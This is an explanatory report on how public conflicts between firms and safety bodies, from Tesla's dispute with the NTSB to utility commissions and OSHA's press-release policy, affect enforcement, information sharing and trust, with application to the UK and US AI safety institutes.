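# Public conflict between AI developers and safety bodies, and its effects on oversight

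## What counts as public conflict with a safety body, and what it can change

Outside organisations check the safety of products such as cars, aircraft, medicines and AI models. When they disagree with the companies that make these products, they usually do so in letters and meetings, but some disputes reach the press, the courts and the legislature. In April 2018 the carmaker Tesla clashed publicly with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, over a crash that killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) follows the exchange day by day. Tesla published details of the crash while the inquiry was still open. The NTSB removed the company from the inquiry, and its chairman said that "uncoordinated releases of incomplete information do not further transportation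 safety". Tesla replied that it had already withdrawn, called the agency "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" and announced a complaint to Congress.

A dispute like this, in which a firm openly challenges a safety body, is a public contest. Firms may start one because an adverse finding can reduce their sales, damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. The effects on the firm and on everyone else the body oversees are much less clear. The body may back off or become stricter. Other firms may decide that talking to it is risky, or that they can ignore it with little consequence. The public may believe the firm, the body or neither. These effects matter in practice for AI because the government bodies that test advanced models depend largely on developers' consent, and a developer that falls out with such a body can stop sending it models.

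### What each kind of safety body can compel

A safety body is any organisation that checks the safety of a firm's products. These bodies differ most in what they can force a firm to do.

A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The regulator for American cars is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order a recall. It also runs cars into walls, shares the results with the public and sets national standards, work that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compared with AI testing.

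An investigative body establishes why an accident happened and makes recommendations, but it cannot punish. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and documents, though carmakers do not have to adopt its recommendations. Much of its access to a manufacturer's knowledge comes through a party agreement, under which the company takes part in the investigation and agrees to leave public statements about it to the NTSB. In 2018 Tesla publicly stressed the NTSB's lack of power, calling it only an "advisory body" and saying that Tesla had excellent relations with NHTSA, which regulates carmakers.

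An evaluator tests a product, often with access the firm has agreed to give. An AI safety institute is a government evaluator of advanced AI models.

| Kind of body | Can it demand information? | Can it order changes? | Can it punish? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | NHTSA |
| Investigator | Often | No, it recommends | No | NTSB |
| Evaluator | Seldom | No | No | UK AI Security Institute |

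The same conduct by a firm therefore has very different consequences depending on the type of safety body. If a carmaker ignores a regulator's demand for crash data, it risks a fine and a court order. If it breaks with an investigator, it loses its place in the inquiry and the investigator loses some of the engineers' help, but the inquiry continues. If an AI developer refuses to work with an evaluator, the test may not happen. Evidence from regulators should be applied to AI safety institutes with care, because a regulator can keep working through a conflict that would leave an evaluator with nothing to examine.

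### Forms of public contest

Denying a finding is the mildest form of public conflict. The firm says that the body has the facts wrong or has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, but the body keeps its data, its powers and its ability to take new cases. Refusing a request goes further because it deprives the body of evidence. A firm may decline to hand over documents, test results or a model, and may say publicly that the body had no right to ask for them.

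A firm can also sue, which moves the dispute to a judge. Or it can release evidence and its own account of an accident or a test before the body has finished checking. Early release does harm even when every published fact is true, because the firm chooses which facts come first, and the body must either stay silent or respond with unfinished work.

Attacking the body's legitimacy means arguing that the organisation is biased, incompetent, seeking publicity or without proper authority. Appealing to politicians means asking the people who control its budget, leadership or legal powers to intervene. The two tactics are often used together, because legislators need a reason to intervene and an accusation of bad faith gives them one.

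Real disputes combine several forms of conflict. Within two weeks in spring 2018, Tesla released evidence early, denied that Autopilot created a safety problem, attacked the NTSB's motives and invoked Congress. If the NTSB had then changed its behaviour, an outsider would have struggled to tell which of the four actions had caused the change. This problem recurs in case histories, and it is a reason to record each form separately instead of just scoring a dispute as "hostile".

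### A point of law, and an attack on the body

A lawsuit is often the least harmful step on that list, though it looks like the most aggressive. Suppose a regulator reads a statute as covering software updates, and a manufacturer thinks it covers only hardware and sues. Both sides file evidence under rules they accept, a judge decides, and the losing side complies or appeals. Whoever wins, the regulator's staff then know more exactly what they may do, and nobody has suggested that they are dishonest.

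An accusation of bad faith has no formal resolution, because no court decides whether an agency cares too much about headlines. The accusation also casts doubt on the agency's other work. If its motives are corrupt, its past and future findings are suspect too, including those about other firms.

Asking what would change if the firm won helps to classify a lawsuit. In the software case, one rule would change. But a firm can also ask a court to hold that the body's structure is unlawful, or that it may not demand documents from anybody, and a win there would severely weaken the body across the whole industry. Such a suit belongs with the attacks on legitimacy, even if its pleadings are polite. Some cases are less clear, and the legal form alone does not settle which kind of contest a suit is, because a firm may bring a narrow suit mainly for the delay, or make legal arguments in court while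 alleging a conspiracy on television.

Public conflict with a safety body is sometimes justified. Safety bodies sometimes misread data, test a product in conditions that no user would meet, or claim powers that the legislature never gave them. A mistaken finding can drive a safe product off the market or send engineers to fix the wrong part. The firm often holds the best evidence of the error, and if the body will not listen in private, publicity may be the only remedy. Honest disagreement is especially likely over AI evaluations because the science is young, and a developer that disputes a result may well be right. British ministers conceded in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that its safeguards work.

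Whether a firm's challenge to a safety body is justified or damaging depends mostly on how the firm conducts it. The body can correct itself if the firm names the specific error, provides the data that would show it, and keeps answering requests in the meantime. A firm that withholds the data and disparages the staff doesn't give the body that chance, even if the firm turns out to have been right about the facts.

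### Three outcomes and how to observe them

Later enforcement means the actions a safety body takes after a conflict, against both the firm that fought it and other firms. A workable measure compares the number of investigations the body opens and penalties it imposes in the two years before and after the conflict, counting rival firms separately because the body may treat the firm that fought it harshly and go easier on others, or the reverse. Investigators and evaluators impose no penalties, so the nearest equivalent for them is the number of critical findings they publish.

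Information sharing is what firms and their employees voluntarily tell the safety body. In industries with reporting schemes, one can count incident reports per unit of activity, such as 100,000 flights. For an AI safety institute, the natural measure is how many new models it receives before release and how many days it has them. A rise in reports can mean that people have become more candid or that more things are going wrong, and only a comparison with events that nobody can hide, such as fatal crashes, can begin to distinguish the two.

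Public trust is the share of people who say in a survey that they trust the firm and, measured separately, the share who say they trust the body. A single number for both would hide the most likely kind of damage, in which a dispute lowers trust in each side. The cleanest way to measure a dispute's effect is an experiment in which researchers show it to a random half of the participants. Stated trust is only a proxy, since people may say they distrust a carmaker and still buy its cars. High trust in a body is also not a good result if the body is wrong.

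The three measures can move in different directions. A body that responds to an attack by imposing more penalties may look stronger on the first measure while firms quietly send it fewer reports. The second measure matters most for an evaluator, which cannot impose penalties.

### The selection effect

Firms choose which findings to contest, which distorts any simple comparison with the findings they accept. This selection effect can produce a large apparent result where no real one exists.

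Suppose a regulator makes 100 adverse findings in a year, 80 on strong evidence and 20 on weak evidence, and its decisions are unaffected when firms publicly dispute them. It penalises the firm in 60% of the strong cases and 20% of the weak ones. Firms can tell which cases are weak, so they publicly dispute 15 of the 20 weak findings and only 5 of the 80 strong ones.

| | Findings | Later penalties | Rate |
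|---|---|---|---|
| Fought, strong evidence | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Fought, weak evidence | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| **All fought** | **20** | **6** | **30%** |
| Accepted, strong evidence | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Accepted, weak evidence | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| **All accepted** | **80** | **46** | **57.5%** |

The example is constructed so that fighting in public has no effect on the risk of a penalty, but someone who saw only the totals would conclude that it cuts the risk roughly in half.

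The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose that firms fight only when they are desperate, and contest 20 of the strong findings and none of the weak ones. The regulator then penalises 12 of the 20 contested cases (60%) and 40 of the 80 others (50%). Contesting a finding now seems to make a penalty more likely, though it again has no effect.

Researchers could remove the illusion by comparing cases with equally strong evidence, but they can rarely judge that strength because firms keep their private views of their own cases to themselves. Better evidence comes from changes that firms did not choose, such as a court ruling that alters the legal risk for a whole industry at once, or from experiments that assign people at random. Case histories have a further selection problem, because journalists write about loud quarrels and seldom about a finding that a firm disputed by letter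 and the body withdrew. They can show how a contest unfolded, but they are poor evidence of how often contests end that way.

### The UK and US AI safety institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, often before release, and researches ways to make them safer. The prime minister announced it as the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023), and it opened on 2 November. The then technology secretary renamed it on 14 February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, as Kyle (2025) explained to a parliamentary committee. In July 2026 the government announced its move to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Its founders gave it no power over developers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that it was "not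 a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would exchange information voluntarily. A later government promised it a statutory footing, but with the aim of strengthening its voluntary role (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found that the country lacked statutory powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a deployment, three of the ten gaps listed in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026). AISI therefore depends on developers' goodwill, and that autumn it went 17 days without its usual early access after the White House asked US developers to hold new models back (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

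The US counterpart does similar work on about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget by ABC News' figures. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the president ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence" on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Its tasks include helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation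 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre cannot require developers to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before deployment. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

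The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because it would then risk its standing as a trusted technical body. The Commons committee worried instead that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a legal right to examine models, with no power to punish, would make AISI more like an accident investigator than a regulator. Whether developers would then tell it more or less than they do now depends on how they treat a body that can compel access but cannot fine them.

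## Models of how agencies respond to attack, and tests of them

An official who expects a firm to attack a decision in public may soften the decision to avoid the trouble, or may treat the firm more strictly from then on. Economists and political scientists have modeled both reactions. In other models, the dispute improves the decision by bringing out evidence. Researchers have tested two of these models on the American state commissions that set electricity prices and on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects nuclear power plants.

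### An official who wants to look competent

In 1972 the economist George Hilton suggested that utility regulators decide cases so as to provoke the least complaint, which he called "minimal squawk" behaviour. In his account, they did this because they hoped for jobs in the industry. Later laws largely blocked such moves. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) instead attributes the behaviour to regulators' wish to look good at their jobs, a motive that is harder to remove by law.

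In Leaver's model, an official regulates a single firm, and an evaluator, who stands for professional peers or future employers, judges the official. The firm's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The official chooses to be tough (open a formal review to cut the firm's revenue) or generous (do nothing). The right choice is toughness when costs are low and generosity when they are high, but the firm does at least as well from generosity in both cases.

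The official receives an estimate of the firm's costs that is sometimes wrong, and able officials receive a correct estimate more often than less able ones. Each official knows her own ability, but the firm and the evaluator do not. She values making the right decision at W and puts weight δ (delta) on her reputation, which is the probability the evaluator assigns to her being able.

The firm first announces when it will speak out. Chance then determines the firm's costs and the official's ability. The official sees her signal and decides, and the firm speaks or stays quiet as announced. Finally, the evaluator revises his opinion of the official. If the official cares enough about her reputation, the firm's best plan is to publicise mistaken tough decisions and otherwise stay quiet. The evaluator knows this plan, so if the firm stays quiet after a tough decision, he can infer that the decision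 was right. He learns nothing about the quality of a generous decision, because the firm stays quiet whether or not it was right.

Suppose half of officials are able and get a signal that is right 90% of the time, while the other half get a signal that is right 60% of the time. The evaluator believes both kinds of official follow their signals.

| What the evaluator sees | Chance, able official | Chance, less able official | Reputation afterwards |
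|---|---|---|---|
| Tough decision, firm silent | 45% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Tough decision, firm exposes a mistake | 5% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Generous decision | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

Reputation, in the last column, is the able officials' share of each row: 45 out of 75, 5 out of 25, and 50 out of 100.

A less able official whose signal favours toughness has a 60% chance of being right if she is tough. Her expected reputation is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, so toughness is worth 0.6W + 0.44δ to her. If she is generous, she has a 40% chance of being right but her reputation is certain to be 0.5, so generosity is worth 0.4W + 0.5δ. She prefers generosity when 0.06δ is greater than 0.2W, or when δ exceeds about 3.3 times W. An able official with the same signal expects a reputation of 0.56 from toughness, so she has no reason to choose generosity to protect her reputation.

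This calculation tests only whether one official would gain by turning generous while the evaluator still believes that everyone follows the signal. It does not give the model's full equilibrium. If many less able officials turned generous, the evaluator would notice and start to treat toughness as a sign of ability and generosity as a reason to doubt it. The less able officials would then have a motive to be tough again.

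Leaver shows that less able officials sometimes follow a tough signal and sometimes ignore it. In the worked case, the effect of reputation is surprisingly mild. When δ is about 5.4 times W, these officials still follow a tough signal 95% of the time. At 14 times W they follow it 90% of the time, and however much they care about reputation, the figure never drops below about 87%. Tough decisions fall from 50% of all decisions to a little under 47%. The effect grows with the gap in ability. If able officials were right 95% of the time and the others 55%, the threshold would fall to about 0.94 times W and the floor to about 74%, so the less able would still act on most of their tough signals.

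### What outsiders can see

The bias towards leniency arises because outsiders can check tough decisions but not generous ones. Leaver also considers the case where they can check both. In the example, a less able official with a tough signal would then expect a reputation of 0.44 from being tough and 0.36 from being generous, so she would follow her signal. If outsiders could check only generous decisions, the bias would reverse and officials would be too tough.

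A commission that fails to cut an electricity price causes no accident, but an aviation regulator that passes an unsafe aircraft may face a crash, an inquiry and front-page blame. Its officials therefore have reason to fear being too lenient as well as too strict. For safety bodies, the model predicts leniency mainly where the harm from a missed fault is slow, scattered or hard to trace. An AI evaluator that overlooks a dangerous capability may be in that position for a long time, whereas the developer can dispute a false alarm the same day.

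The model also assumes that the firm tells the truth or says nothing. If a firm denounced every adverse decision, and everyone knew it, a sensible observer would learn nothing from its complaints, and officials would have no reputational reason to give way. Real observers may not be so careful. Leaver's model also does not fit attacks on motives well, such as Tesla's on the NTSB, because they contain no checkable claim about a particular decision.

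Leaver also assumes that only one informed outsider is watching the agency. The bias should shrink, Leaver expects, as more informed groups watch, though consumers and environmental campaigners often struggle to organise.

### Commissioners' terms and electricity bills

Nobody can observe how much an official cares about reputation, so Leaver needed a measurable stand-in and chose the length of a commissioner's term in office. A commissioner enjoys the satisfaction of a good decision for as long as she stays in post, while her reputation pays off after she leaves. A shorter term therefore puts more weight on reputation. Leaver's formula for a term of T years and a yearly discount rate i is

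δ = 1 / [(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1].

At a discount rate of 5%, it gives a weight of about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. If W is 1, those two values fall on either side of the 3.3 threshold in the worked case.

The model predicts that commissions with longer terms will open more reviews of electricity companies, especially when the companies' costs are falling and a price cut is due. Leaver compared this with capture theory, in which firms win regulators over with bribes or favours. Capture theory predicts fewer reviews under longer terms, because a briber and an official need time to build trust.

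The data cover 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed their commissioners' terms in that period, and four of them ended with shorter ones. Leaver compared companies there with companies in 24 states that kept long terms.

| | Companies facing a new review, 1982 | 1990 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that changed terms | 63.6% | 4.6% | 59.0 points |
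| States that kept long terms | 57.1% | 24.5% | 32.6 points |

Reviews fell by 26.4 percentage points more where terms had changed. The standard error is 14.6 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Regressions that control for past reviews and many features of the companies, commissions and states provide stronger evidence. Lengthening a term from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by 6.3 percentage points on average. The increase was 12.4 points for companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most, as the squawk model predicts.

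Each extra year in the term was also associated with household prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver put the saving at about $20 per household a year, but this assumes a household uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times as much as a typical American home. A saving nearer $7 is more plausible. The final version, Leaver (2009), published under the same title in the *American Economic Review*, reports effects in the same direction on reviews and bills.

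Other explanations could produce these results. Longer terms may have attracted more review requests from companies, which ask for reviews when they want to raise prices, and the yearbooks Leaver used did not consistently record who had asked. In that case, though, bills should have risen with term length. Commissioners with longer terms may also review more because they have had time to learn the job. Against this, Leaver points to 11 states that shortened terms between 1976 and 1988. The share of companies under review there dropped by about 20 percentage points around the change, rather than declining gradually as one would expect if commissions were slowly losing experience.

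*Squawking & Capture*, a critique from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, doubts that term length separates fear of criticism from capture. It argues that short terms leave less time to collect favours, which may make each favour more valuable, and that the opinion a commissioner cares about may be the utility's own. It adds that capture in practice usually means that large firms have more influence than small ones, which Leaver could have tested by comparing large utilities with small ones. These are fair objections to a broad reading of the result, but Leaver makes a narrower claim, that the estimates contradict a model in which firms simply buy decisions but cannot rule out that officials respond to both bribes and criticism and that firms found criticism cheaper.

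A larger gap for the study of public conflict is that the data contain no press releases, hostile interviews or complaints to legislators. The data show that commissioners with longer terms were tougher when costs fell, and the model provides one explanation, but they are not evidence that any commissioner backed away from a review because a utility had threatened to embarrass her.

Leaver advises giving critics on the other side a voice, for instance by subsidising consumer forums, and commissioning independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. Leaver also favours longer terms, and warned that a five-year limit for the governor of the Bank of Italy, introduced after scandals in 2005, might make officials more timid.

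### Political spending as a warning

A firm can also warn an agency before any particular decision is pending. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. They cite, among other things, 1999 newspaper reports that Microsoft had lobbied against funding for the Justice Department's antitrust office, which was then suing the company.

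Agencies choose which firms to inspect and how hard to press them without knowing which ones would ask politicians to intervene over a penalty. A firm that would do so wants the agency to know it. But any firm can make that claim without spending anything, so the agency has little reason to believe it. Heavy political spending is more convincing because it is expensive and a firm that would not follow through has less to gain from it.

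An agency can then rationally inspect the worse offender less. In an invented example, an inspection costs the agency 1 and correcting a violation is worth 10. A firm that spends nothing on politics breaks the rules 30% of the time and accepts its penalties, so the agency gains an average of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from each inspection. A big donor breaks the rules 45% of the time but fights every penalty, which costs the agency 8, so inspecting it yields an average of 0.45 × (10 − 8) − 1 = −0.1. The agency therefore doesn't inspect the donor, which gives the donor even less reason to comply.

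Gordon and Hafer's model has an equilibrium of this kind, in which large donors comply less than small ones and face less monitoring. It also predicts that firms with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending. A likely reason is that an agency can hardly ignore a fault that everyone knows about, so spending to warn it off has little effect.

Gordon and Hafer tested both predictions with Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection data on 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They report strong evidence that the commission monitored the plants of big political spenders less, and qualified support for the prediction about visible problems. These results bear more directly on safety than those on electricity prices. They are also more troubling, because in the model the firms that are inspected less are the ones that need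 more inspection.

The inspection result has other possible explanations. Companies choose how much to spend, so the selection effect applies. A rich parent company might also both donate more and run better plants, which would justify fewer inspections. Or the money might work through politicians, without intimidating the agency. *Power Play* (2023), a study of electricity companies' campaign contributions, treats them as "implicit bribes" that give politicians a reason to pressure regulators for the donor's benefit. In Gordon and Hafer's model, by contrast, the agency goes easy on the company to avoid political intervention, so no politician has to act.

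The prediction about visible problems could help to distinguish these accounts. A firm buying protection would presumably want more of it when in trouble, whereas a firm sending a warning would spend less because the warning had stopped working. The evidence for the warning theory is weaker on this point, which is a problem for the theory.

### Agencies that answer in kind

The official in Leaver's model makes one decision, but most agencies deal with the same firms for decades, which gives them a reason to answer an attack with more enforcement. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. The firm can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The agency can be flexible, overlooking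 trivial breaches and allowing time for repairs, or strict, penalising every breach it finds.

The following payoffs to the firm are the ones that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in computer tournaments of the game.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single encounter the firm should evade, because its payoff is then 5 instead of 3 if the agency is not strict, and 1 instead of 0 if it is. The agency also has an incentive to be strict, since it can easily collect penalties from a firm that complies in good faith. But if the firm evades and the agency is strict, the firm gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

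Repetition can sustain cooperation if the agency starts out flexible, turns strict after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again as soon as the firm complies. Let w be the weight the firm gives to the next encounter relative to this one, for instance the probability that there will be one. Steady compliance yields 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, or 3/(1 − w). Permanent evasion yields 5 once and 1 in every later encounter, which is worse than steady compliance if w is above 1/2. The firm could also alternate between evasion and compliance, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This yields 5/(1 − w²), which is less than steady compliance if w is above 2/3.

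Scholz draws three conditions from the theory. The agency's strategy must be "at once vengeful and forgiving", the firm must care about future encounters, and the surrounding incentives must favour cooperation. For example, the agency must have the resources to detect evasion and impose a penalty that hurts the firm. A firm that is about to close, or that expects a friendly legislature to abolish the agency, gives little weight to future encounters (a low w) and so has little reason to cooperate.

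This game does not include publicity, so its prediction about a public contest depends on whether the agency treats the firm's conduct as evasion. Refusing to hand over crash data clearly counts, but a lawsuit over the meaning of a statute should not, because the firm can keep complying while the judge decides. Under this strategy, an agency that mistakes honest criticism for defiance and turns strict can start a long cycle of retaliation if the firm responds in kind, even though the firm had not evaded anything at the start.

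In 1992, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite turned this reasoning into practical advice with a theory called responsive regulation. Its best-known device is the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is the base, where most cases should begin and end. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a level when a firm will not cooperate and comes back down when it does.

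Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with severe sanctions in reserve seldom has to use them and can be friendly to the firms it regulates. Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe ones. If a regulator can only write a letter or shut down the largest employer in the region, the firm will expect another letter. Inexpensive intermediate sanctions help, such as the press releases in which the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA names offenders.

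The pyramid suits regulators best. An investigator has perhaps one step above persuasion, which is to remove a firm from the inquiry, as the NTSB did with Tesla. An evaluator that tests AI models by agreement can only persuade, so any escalation has to come from a minister, a legislature or a separate regulator. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect such an evaluator to get tougher after an attack, however determined its staff are.

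Scholz's argument is also partly a recommendation. It shows that answering defiance with strictness serves an agency in the long run, but not that officials will do it. A commissioner who leaves in two years has to go through an unpleasant fight now, while her successors get most of the benefit. This suggests another possible explanation for Leaver's results, because longer terms would make officials more willing to open a difficult review to influence a utility's later behaviour, even if they did not fear criticism.

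### Quarrels that produce evidence

Leaver's suggestion of subsidised consumer groups has a counterpart in a theory in which conflict is useful. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models a decision-maker who hires people to look for arguments for and against a change of policy. The decision-maker cannot easily verify how hard someone has searched, but everyone can see the resulting decision, so pay has to depend on the decision. This makes it expensive to have one person search both sides.

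In a simplified version, a search for evidence in favor of a change succeeds 40% of the time, a search for evidence against it succeeds independently at the same rate, and each search costs 1. If the searcher finds evidence on one side only, the decision goes that way. If she finds both or neither, the status quo stands. If she is paid whenever the decision departs from the status quo, one search gives her a 40% chance of being paid. Two searches give her only 48%, because she earns nothing if both succeed. The second search adds 8 points, so she won't make it unless the reward is at least 12.5 times its cost.

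When there are two advocates, one for each side, each earns a reward if the decision goes her way. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of earning it (0.4 × 0.6), so a reward of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is enough to make searching worthwhile. For the same two searches, the employer pays a single searcher an average of 6 times the cost of one search, but pays the two advocates an average of only 2 times that cost in total.

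On this view, a firm that disputes a safety finding may be useful, because each side has every reason to look for faults that the other would rather not find or mention. A regulator that prepares for a challenge may also check its measurements more carefully. Whoever makes the final decision then has more evidence than either side would have gathered alone.

Advocacy works well under certain conditions, which public contests often fail to meet. Someone other than the two advocates, such as a judge, a commission or a minister, has to make the decision. Both sides must be able to search for evidence. Ideally neither can hide what it finds, since an advocate has a motive to hide whatever hurts her case. Courts deal with concealment by ordering each side to disclose documents. A quarrel in the press has no such rule, so a firm can release its favourable crash data and withhold the rest.

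*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, studies two adversaries who pay for public information to sway a decision-maker. When evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, that person gathers less and the opponent gathers more. Laboratory subjects behaved much as the theory predicts, making mistakes in about 15% of cases. In the model, evidence becomes public as soon as anyone buys it, which reduces the effect of unequal costs. When a developer shuts an evaluator out, evidence becomes much harder for the evaluator to get and the developer supplies more of the record, but nothing forces the developer to publish what it finds.

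Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a related remedy, tripartism, in which a public-interest group would have a seat in negotiations and the same information and right to sue firms as the regulator. The group could protest when the regulator was too lenient, exposing the generous mistakes that remain invisible in Leaver's model. For AI evaluations, this would mean giving outside researchers enough access to criticise an evaluator for missing a danger, so that criticism doesn't come only from developers objecting to false alarms.

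### Threats and open fights

In Leaver's model and in Gordon and Hafer's, officials soften because a firm might start a fight. Neither study followed an agency before and after an actual fight. Public fights may even be the cases where the threat failed to deter the agency, so an agency could look firm in its public disputes while quietly avoiding the firms most likely to start one. Comparing enforcement before and after famous fights would miss this avoidance. Scholz's theory does cover what happens after a fight, but its prediction depends on sanctions that many safety bodies lack.

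Counting enforcement actions against each firm would help to distinguish the theories. If officials fear exposure of their mistakes, they should be lenient towards every firm that could expose them, including firms that have never attacked the agency. If they are responding to political power, they should be lenient only towards firms that spend heavily on politics. An agency following Scholz's strategy should become stricter with the firm that refused to cooperate, treat its rivals as before, and relax once the firm complies. The advocacy theory predicts fewer wrong decisions, which are much harder to count than enforcement actions, and makes no prediction about severity.

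## Statistical studies of publicity, political ties and cooperation

Firms' public attacks on agencies are hard to count, but agencies keep detailed records of inspections, charges and fines. Economists have used these records to measure what happens when an agency publicly names an offender, when a firm cooperates with an investigation, and when a firm has allies in Congress. In the best of these studies, it was nearly random which firms the agency named or which had allies, and this greatly reduces the selection effect.

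### A cutoff for press releases

In May 2009 the workplace-safety regulator OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not aim for a penalty just below it, and a factory with a $41,000 penalty was probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty. Comparing what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, comes close to an experiment in which OSHA chooses at random which offenders to publicise.

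*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) also used the cutoff to study how other employers reacted. The sample was 9,761 inspections of workplaces in the same sector as a penalised firm and within 5 km of it, all within three years of the penalty. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near firms just above the cutoff than near firms just below it. But the offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the cutoff affected neighbours only through press releases, one release prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 / 0.24), a fall of 73% from the average of 2.3. The effect is smaller over wider areas.

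| Workplaces in the same sector within | Fewer violations per inspection | Average without a release | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

The direction of the effect is well supported. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found no jump in violations at invented cutoffs and no effect on workplaces in other sectors. Before 2009, the effect appeared only in New England and the Southeast, where OSHA's offices already used the $40,000 rule. The size of the effect is much less certain. Given the standard error, the true fall in violations within 5 km could be as small as a fifth.

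Johnson also found fewer serious injuries, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how large the drop was. In counties with strong unions, for example, Johnson estimates that a release prevented 0.94 accident-triggered inspections per group of neighbouring workplaces, which is more than the 0.36 that the average group had.

### One press release and 210 inspections

The study's best-known claim is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would. Johnson explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a typical release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km, and they find 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. The release therefore has the same effect as 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 inspections, or about 194 with these rounded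 inputs.

The estimate of 210 depends heavily on the size of the area counted. In the 2017 draft, Johnson counted only workplaces within 5 km, which received about 20 inspections per group, and arrived at "at least 40". Both versions also count a press release's effect on neighbours but count an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If employers hear about each other's inspections without a press release, 210 is too high. OSHA also can't replace inspections with press releases, because each release needs an inspection that ended in a large penalty, and only about 1% of inspections did.

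Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with fewer injuries. But those other things should be much the same on both sides of the penalty cutoff for press releases, so this objection is largely met. He also complained, more persuasively, that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty got no press release, so the policy did little to expose widespread carelessness. According to the magazine, the Trump administration later dropped the policy.

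### Why employers reacted

Employers might have reduced violations because they feared OSHA's fines or because they feared how their own workers would react. Johnson compared places where workers had more bargaining power with places where they had less. In counties with strong unions, a press release cut violations within 10 km by 1.77 per inspection, but it had no measurable effect where unions were weak. He found the same split between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay union fees. He argues that bad publicity gives workers a reason to quit, ask for more pay or demand repairs, and that employers fix hazards to avoid this.

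Alternatively, employers may have read the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. If so, they should mainly have fixed the faults described in the release. Violations of the safety standards that the penalised firm had broken and violations of all other standards each fell by 0.22 per inspection, and Johnson takes these equal falls as evidence against this explanation. But violations of the standards the firm had broken were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25%, compared with 15% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but some learning remains plausible. Strongly unionised counties also differ from others in their industries and politics, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of workers' power.

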